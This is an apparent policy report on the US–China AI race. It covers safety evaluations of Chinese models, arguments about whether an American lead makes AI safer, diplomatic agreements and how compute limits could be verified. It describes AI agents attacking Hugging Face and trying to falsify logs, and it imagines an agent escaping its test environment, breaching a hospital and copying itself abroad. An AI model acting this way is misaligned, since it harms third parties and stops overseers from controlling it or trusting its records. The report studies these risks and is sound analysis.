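There is reason to be cautious about CAISI's results because it is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces chip controls against China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI also chose the tests and the models for comparison. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 evaluation adds some independence, though Britain is an American ally. Anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests, which is the strongest check on the results.

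The method may also have favoured the American side. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models' weights on its own computers, but the weights of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are not public, so it cannot have done this with those two. Closed models normally come with their company's filters, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights. The comparison is a fair test of what a criminal can easily use, but a less fair one of how well each company trained its model. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, so if its results were within the 5% to 12% range, open release alone cannot explain the difference.

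### Country, company and distance from the frontier

Safety policies seem to depend mostly on the individual company. The American companies in the index range from first to seventh place, so they differ more from one another than the two countries' averages do. In seven months, xAI fell three places and Meta rose two, although both are American.

Distance from the frontier also matters. The three companies with the most capable models have the three highest grades, and Mistral, which is much further behind, has the lowest. Frontier companies are the first to face new dangers, and they have more money and staff for safety work. But no Chinese company is at the frontier, so nobody can yet compare a Chinese frontier developer with an American one.

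Among companies behind the frontier, nationality explains little of the difference in the index. It may matter more for safeguards against misuse, where the Chinese models CAISI tested were consistently weaker than the American ones. Chinese rules probably contribute by directing companies' efforts towards political content. Open release is another likely cause, but the tests include too few American open-weight models to separate the two effects. Z.ai's better results suggest that a Chinese company can improve its safeguards without a change in national policy.

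## Whether an American lead makes AI safer

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China usually give two reasons. One is that a leader with months to spare can use them to make its models safe. The other is that a dictatorship with the strongest AI could make its rule permanent and dominate other countries. But a country that wants a lead for the sake of safety has to slow down at some point and use it up, while a country that wants to stay more powerful than its rival has a reason never to slow down.

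### The argument about time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the best-known case for using a lead to slow down. It has four premises:

- Extra time would make AI safer. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.
- Developers in authoritarian states may not slow down when those in democracies do.
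- If democracies slow down by more than their lead, those developers will overtake them.
- The world would be in more danger if that happened.

The lead therefore limits how far democracies can slow down. Amodei concludes, in a passage quoted by Qian, that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". He wants limits on China's access to chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might be needed for only a few years. In January, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

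Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the most dangerous period to be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A developer might then need to stop for six months to check that it could still control them. It could give up part of a two-year lead to do so, but with a two-month lead it would have "no margin at all for safety".

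Going by Amodei's own figures, the present American lead seems too short. It is six or seven months, only a little over half of the shortest extension he asks for. The rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead or from the last step of his plan, an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

### What a seven-month lead would buy

Suppose the United States appears to be seven months ahead. Estimates of the gap can be wrong by months, and a rival can copy some of the leader's progress, so assume that error and copying together reduce that lead by one to three months. The table shows how long American developers could slow down if China kept its present speed.

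| Months lost to error and copying | Longest complete stop | Longest period at half speed | Longest stop that leaves a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |

Working at half speed for a year delays the next level of capability by six months, the same as stopping for six months. The United States could therefore gain four to six months, which is between a sixth and a half of the one to two years that Amodei wants. That is enough time for three or four delays as long as Anthropic's six-week one. The United States could use its lead only once, unless it later pulled ahead again.

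The real figure could be higher, because China may need more than seven months to reach the present American level. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, suggests that American companies could therefore slow down together and keep their lead, though it presents this as speculation. If American companies stopped for six months and China progressed at half its usual speed during that time, the lead would shrink by only three months.

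Theft of a model's weights could make the figure much lower. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and quick fixes were very unlikely to raise them to four or five.

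### Whether the leader would use its time for safety

A lead over China does not give any one American company time to slow down, because its closest competitors are also American. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree to limit the speed of progress, with an exemption from competition law.

The government would also have to accept a slowdown. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump has rejected one because he does not want to lose the lead over China. Amodei, by contrast, would give up some of that lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly criticizes Aschenbrenner for assuming that an American government with a lead would make safety an important goal. The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force show that the administration has some interest in safety,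 but neither limits the speed of development.

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up, and the two affect safety differently. Suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are 31 months from it. If the Americans wait just below that level until the Chinese are about to reach it, they have 31 months to prepare. If they speed up and get there in 18 months, their lead grows from seven months to 13, but they still have 31 months to prepare. If export controls instead delay the Chinese by six months, the Americans have 37 months to prepare.

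Speeding up could still help if the last months are the most useful for safety research. Some supporters of racing argue that researchers need very capable models to study, and that such models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a developer moving twice as fast has half as long to use each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also point out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer is unwilling to stop.

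Anthropic has a similar problem. Its lead helps it raise safety standards but also speeds up the field, as Amodei admits. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that it could improve their standards from second place.

Chip controls may not address China's reasons for racing. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's plan with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while its rival sprints to catch up. In that model, the rival stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing. Chip controls can still gain time, as the example above shows, but they do not make China more willing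 to slow down.

### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard several people in Washington say that a larger American lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how large it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. American policy seems based on the idea that a larger lead is always better. Qian argues that without a target, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI development.

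Qian thinks anxiety about China has more influence than measurements do. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to China's other advantages, such as the data its surveillance system collects. Qian replies that American and Chinese developers pre-train their models largely on the same internet, which is mostly Western. Pre-training also matters less than it did. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

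The objection is a strong argument against seeking the largest possible lead, but it does not show that a larger lead would be useless. Supporters could answer it by promising to slow down once the lead reached a stated size. If they thought safety work would take six months and expected to lose up to three more to error and copying, they could set that size at nine months. Anthropic's policy comes closest to such a promise, but it gives no figure for a "significant lead."

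Many safety measures would reduce the American lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would reduce American progress in the race by about 1% to 2%. It compares this with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Both figures are rough.

### The argument about power

Supporters of racing to build very capable AI argue that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival. They add that such AI may arrive soon and that an authoritarian government would use it to control its own citizens and coerce other countries. They conclude that the United States must build it before China does.

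Aschenbrenner explains how a dictator could use such AI at home. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a rebellion. Robots controlled by AI would always obey, and other systems could watch every citizen and detect lies. A dictatorship with these tools might last forever, unlike any before it. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, American ones included, so he wants a world in which people can still disagree and correct their mistakes.

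Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what better technology can do abroad. A coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. It could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, he thinks.

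Others have put the case more briefly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

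The claim about repression at home is plausible, but it is a weak reason to seek a lead. To repress its own citizens, a government needs AI that is powerful relative to them, not to foreign rivals, so models a few months behind the frontier might be enough. An American lead could protect other countries from Chinese coercion without protecting people in China.

The claim about military domination depends on how much AI speeds up weapons development. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, a seven-month lead equals about six years of ordinary progress, far less than the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single step in capability would be decisive. They suggest that a country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI, but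 not one only slightly behind. The leader would also have to manufacture the new weapons, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and allies. But he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He also accepts that democracies need enough military and technological strength to defend themselves, though they can have that without an overwhelming lead.

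### Who else could take power

An elected leader could also use obedient machines to replace people who might refuse an illegal order. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate when a government uses them against its own people. He supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

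Democracies are probably less likely to abuse such power, because courts, voters and journalists can stop or remove a leader. But these checks work only if officials and soldiers obey the law when a leader tells them not to, and AI could make them unnecessary. The advantage of an American lead therefore depends on stronger checks inside the United States. A larger lead would also leave other countries less able to resist an American leader who escaped those checks.

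A company could also gain too much power, and it could do so without breaking any law. Kumari reports that Sam Altman named loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as two major risks of AI. A company with far better AI than anyone else could earn enormous profits and influence elections. The government might come to depend on the company's models for defence, which would make it harder to punish the company.

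Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A speed limit on all companies could help the leaders by making it harder for others to catch up. This is a good reason for legislators rather than company executives to set the limit, though it does not show that a limit would be bad for safety. Amodei also wants legislation, but Anthropic would benefit if the law followed the company's proposals too closely.

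### Losing control and provoking a war

A country gains nothing from winning the AI race if it cannot control the AI it has built. An intelligence explosion is one of the most likely ways to get a decisive lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely. An AI that escaped control could harm both Americans and Chinese, whichever country built it.

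They list five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with harmful goals take power.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting very powerful AI.
- A series of smaller disruptions causes society to collapse.
- People gradually hand control to AI because of competitive pressure.

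Of the five risks, technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly prevent only one, a takeover by AI with harmful goals. Suppose the risks are independent and each has a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 23%, and removing one lowers it only to about 19%. The real risks may not be independent, but the calculation shows why a technical success would not be enough to make racing safe.

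If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, they would have a strong reason to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, gives reasons to doubt they would start a war. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the American programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories could become more dangerous during an AI race. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without doing the United States more harm than it can bear.

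The Chinese government sees American dominance as a danger in itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The same objection would apply to a Chinese monopoly, and the newspaper speaks for a government that wants fewer restrictions on its own industry, but Chinese leaders have some reason for concern. Amodei has said that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", The Decoder reports, and Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces.

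### Whether racing is in a country's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is a bad choice for a country that cares only about itself. They assign each outcome a value for that country and revise the values as they add objections.

| View of the race | Neither country races | Only this country races | Both countries race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
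| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the bottom row, racing is better if the rival races and just as good as holding back if the rival holds back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice if the rival's decision is already fixed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If China were certain to race whenever the United States did, racing would be worth 1 to the United States, the value in the bottom row. Holding back would be worth more than 1 on average if the chance that China raced anyway were below two-thirds. That threshold is only an illustration, because they warn that only the order of their values matters. But China's intentions are still very important,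 because the case for holding back depends on how likely China is to race anyway. China does not currently appear to be in a race to AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two ways to stop a rival from racing, cooperation and deterrence. Under deterrence, each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. This could slow development for a while, but better algorithms might eventually let developers work without large data centres. If projects became hard to sabotage, countries might have to threaten missile strikes instead. They therefore think deterrence is worth studying but are unsure whether it would be safer than a race.

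### Questions of fact and of value

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and some of the evidence could appear within a few years.

| Question | Evidence that should make sceptics favour a larger lead | Evidence that should make supporters doubt its value |
|---|---|---|
| Do extra months make AI safer? | Faults that developers fix during a pause do not return in later models | The same faults return in each generation |
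| Will the leader slow down? | Companies or Congress name a sufficient lead in advance and slow down when they reach it | The lead grows, but development does not slow down |
| Is a short lead decisive? | A slightly better model gives one side a lasting military advantage | Rivals catch up before the leader can use its advantage |
| Is Beijing racing to build superintelligence? | It reserves its best chips for one secret project | It keeps sharing chips among many developers and allowing open release |
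| Can American institutions control whoever leads? | Courts and Congress stop a company or president from misusing AI | Officials or executives use it to avoid oversight |

People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about racing. Suppose racing raised the chance of human extinction by five percentage points and lowered the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by ten. It would then make sense only to someone who considered permanent authoritarian rule at least half as bad as extinction. Experiments cannot settle that comparison, or whether an American government should give equal weight to people in other countries, who would share the risk without having a vote.

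Delay could also mean that more people die of diseases AI might have helped to cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether to accept more such deaths to lower the risk to everyone is a value judgement, and it also depends on how much the extra time would improve safety.

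## What rival governments have agreed and what they could verify

If China slowed down as well, American developers could spend longer on safety without losing their lead. But the two governments have only promised to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, in general terms, to keep humans in control. No published agreement limits what either country may develop, and neither could yet reliably check whether the other was obeying a limit.

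### The record from Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together, but they set no rules. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, supported official testing of new models before release.

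American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their accounts had little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI. The two sides held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

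Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts, so it is better documented than anything they have since agreed about military AI. Neither had to concede much, since neither is known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement does not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or advises a leader how to respond, although a false warning could lead a human to fire.

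Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the outcome as a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that China then confirmed the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, and that both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

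The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, UDN reports. These officials have bargained with each other before, but a tariff dispute could interrupt AI safety discussions that are held as part of trade talks.

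Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of results. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the list included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives almost the same terms but refers throughout to AI rather than super intelligence. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

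The two accounts differ more on the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff (2026). Global Times (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase that could cover weapons, chatbots or both.

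VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, so the only public evidence for it is a summary by one American official, Bessent. He had no obvious reason to invent it, and it fits what Xi had accepted for nuclear weapons, but China has not publicly committed to the wider military understanding. The claim that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has even less support, because neither Bessent nor Xi listed any in his remarks.

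Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, their armed forces would not know what to do differently. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or must confirm each strike. The difference is large when a swarm of drones might choose hundreds of targets in an hour. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

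UDN reported that the second session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts. By early December neither government appeared to have published a result, and it was unclear whether the session had taken place.

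Military contacts were easier to follow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time in 2026.

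### How a warning would travel

Berkowitz reports that people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That hotline connected leaders who already knew there was a crisis. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, and several people have to act before either president hears about it.

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai, the company would first have to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The agents had also tried to falsify the logs, which investigators would need to work out what had happened.

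The company then has to tell its government, though no federal law requires it to. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in that exposed patients' records might not qualify. A report to California does not automatically reach the officials who deal with Beijing.

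The hospital would probably have to report the attack much sooner. Since November 2025, Chinese organisations have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Beijing could therefore learn of an attack on a hospital by computers in the United States days before Washington learned that it was an accident. Preventing such misunderstandings is one of the channel's main purposes. Chinese rules leave a similar gap in the other direction, because they mainly cover attacks on an organisation's own systems rather than harm that its AI does elsewhere.

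Once American officials know about the incident, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. American officials would report the break-in immediately under Triolo's standard, but under Chan's they might wait until the hospital's systems failed, when a warning would be less useful. However, a very low threshold could produce so many reports of minor intrusions that officials stopped reading them carefully.

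The warning could also fail. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if someone answers, Chinese officials might suspect that "our AI did it by accident" was a cover story for spying. The company's logs could help convince them, but might also reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it had found. The company's lawyers might object too, because an early admission could help the hospital sue. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well each side protects sensitive information.

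Finally, someone has to stop the agent. If it is running on the company's own servers, the company can shut it down and tell the hospital which accounts and files it used. If it has copied itself to rented computers in a third country, neither government may be able to act quickly. An agent running on an open-weight model is even harder to stop, because the developer may not know who is running the model. A channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries. Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, would have no right to a warning.

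Most of the details remain undecided. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been short in September and that the two countries had left specific problems for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a Chinese state-media account. It lists several questions for the two sides to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- how soon one government must inform the other
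- which information they must share
- what happens if one of them fails to report an incident

Each government would also need technical staff for the channel and a law requiring companies to report incidents. American officials are considering mandatory reporting, and a California state senator told the same Chinese account that his state could try cooperation before the federal government did.

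VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The channel may be worthwhile even if it works only a few times, since it could prevent a war over a misunderstanding. But it depends on each side telling the truth, so it cannot show whether either is secretly developing a more dangerous model.

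### What a limit on development would require

A country cannot count its rival's intelligence or directly measure how capable a secret model is. An agreement would have to limit something inspectors can observe, such as chips, data centres or the compute that goes into a single training run. The amount of compute is:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

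Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to cover a model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed, it needs about 97,000 H100s to reach the limit in a month. In standard servers, those chips would draw roughly 125 megawatts, and a site of that size is difficult to hide from satellites. The developer could use a third as many chips for three months, but it would have to keep the secret for longer.

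A fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, about 24,000 H100s could do in a month what took 97,000 sixteen months earlier. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have to count post-training, which now uses a large share of compute, and stop developers from splitting a run among several smaller sites.

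Trade records and satellite images are already available, but they leave large gaps. The high estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 exceeds the low estimate by enough chips for 13 simultaneous training runs, each using 10^26 operations over a month. Satellite images can narrow that range by locating the buildings that house the chips, but they can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

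Inspectors could count the chips in the buildings. This is established practice in arms control, but random visits take time to find a violation. If one of 50 declared sites is breaking the rules and inspectors visit ten at random, they have a 20% chance of visiting that site. After four such rounds, the chance is about 59%. They would find an undeclared site only with help from intelligence services or an informant.

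A trusted server can also check a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Nvidia has developed optional software for this, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require some form of location check within 180 days of becoming law. But that July, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept American location software, and the US government would not trust location software from Huawei.

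The hardest task is finding out what the chips are doing without seeing the model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. A fingerprint cannot be turned back into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can check whether they match it. The developer would keep a full record of its training. Inspectors would choose some of the fingerprints and have a computer that both sides trust rerun the relevant part of the training. If the results matched, the developer had probably described the run truthfully. The inspectors would learn how much compute the run used without needing to take the weights.

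This method still needs tamper-resistant chips and a computer that neither country can spy on. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

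The table compares the main methods. Most of the times are rough judgements, because the methods' developers rarely give firm dates. The exception is the 180 days specified in the American bill.

| Method | What it can show | State of the method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and trade records | Large data centres and approximate chip numbers | In use | None |
| Inspections of data centres | Number and type of chips at known sites | Established in other fields | Months after an agreement |
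| Location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner claims | Optional software for some Nvidia chips | 180 days under the American bill |
| Monitoring devices or secure chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Designs and early research | Probably several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Possible now | Depends on legal protection |

A whistleblower could reveal a project that monitoring equipment had missed, but a Chinese researcher who told foreign inspectors about one would risk prison, and an American could face prosecution if the project was secret. For at least several years, a strict limit would therefore depend on methods that can detect large violations but not small or well-hidden ones.

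Detecting a violation is useful only if the other country responds, which it could do by resuming its own development, restricting chip sales or imposing sanctions. It would have to act quickly, because a late response would not remove the lead the violator had gained in secret. A seven-month American lead would partly protect the United States from a Chinese violation that stayed secret for three months. China, being behind, would have no such protection from an American violation, so it would need faster or more intrusive checks to feel equally safe.

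Even established nuclear inspections can break down. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States could inspect each other's nuclear bases, but the visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal and wants the two larger nuclear powers to make substantial cuts first. It might make a similar demand about American computing power.

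### Whether China would slow down too

In September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the idea of slowing AI development. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected even tighter American controls. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted China's access to rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

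Xi's statements about human control are consistent with the Foreign Ministry's position. A government can want AI to obey people and still want it as soon as possible, particularly if it thinks obedience depends mainly on regulation. Trump holds a similar combination of views. In Shenzhen he said that "we have to watch it" but rejected any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, according to VOA.

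Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines for AI systems, which included not copying or improving themselves without human approval, not helping to build weapons of mass destruction and not deceiving their developers. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. In October 2025 both signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. These scientists can influence officials but do not decide policy, and the government has not adopted the prohibition.

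China's position as the follower affects which kind of slowdown it might accept. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of six and a half months is worth about 7.6 points. If both countries worked at half speed, the gap would still be 7.6 points, but China would need 13 months to cover it. An equal reduction in speed would therefore keep China in second place for longer.

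A ceiling on how capable models can be would suit China better, because the American companies would reach it first and have to wait there while their Chinese competitors caught up. Limits on the size of training runs would have a similar effect, since the United States has far more chips and would have to leave more of them unused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader also waits for the follower. The terms that would give Beijing the most reason to agree would thus be the hardest for Washington to accept. They would also not meet Amodei's condition that the United States slow down only as far as it can while keeping its lead.

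Even if China refused any agreement, an American pause could slow its developers somewhat, because they would have fewer new American models to copy. China could also benefit from a shared pause by using the time to make more of its own chips, which gives American officials reason to doubt that a Chinese promise to pause would reflect concern about safety.

On present evidence, China would probably not match a slowdown that American companies began on their own. It is harder to say whether it would accept a limit on both countries, because there is no public sign that Washington has offered one. Beijing's decision to turn away powerful American chips suggests that it does not expect the contest to end within a year or two, so a short delay should frighten it less. A proposal to test whether China would accept a shared limit would have to be small enough for both sides to risk, such as a temporary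 cap on the largest training runs with inspections at a few sites.

### What rivals could do without a treaty

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for tools that rivals could share, which are easier to agree on than a common speed of AI development. For example, a developer can use another country's test for loss of control without showing anyone its model or its results. Inspection equipment would be more useful if engineers from rival countries designed it together, since each side could check it for hidden ways to spy or cheat.

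Sharing safety research carries a risk, because some of it also makes models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it became one of the methods that made ChatGPT commercially successful. Detailed results from tests for biological or cyber dangers could also show a rival or a criminal what to try next. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues found verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation than work that reveals sensitive capabilities.

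In the 1960s American officials spoke publicly about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would build its own. They shared the idea but not the details. A developer could similarly publish a method for stopping runaway agents but keep its model secret.

Former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, said the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can read those interviews too, which gives it a reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the next stage cover a less sensitive subject, what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries could compare such rules without describing any particular model.

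China wants international bodies to do much of this work. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China would like to base in Shanghai. A month later the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can restrict a developer.

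Such bodies give a voice to countries that would share the risks of frontier AI but have no influence over the companies that build it. They can also support narrower rules. China and the Netherlands recently issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The Netherlands matters more than its size suggests because the chip industry depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

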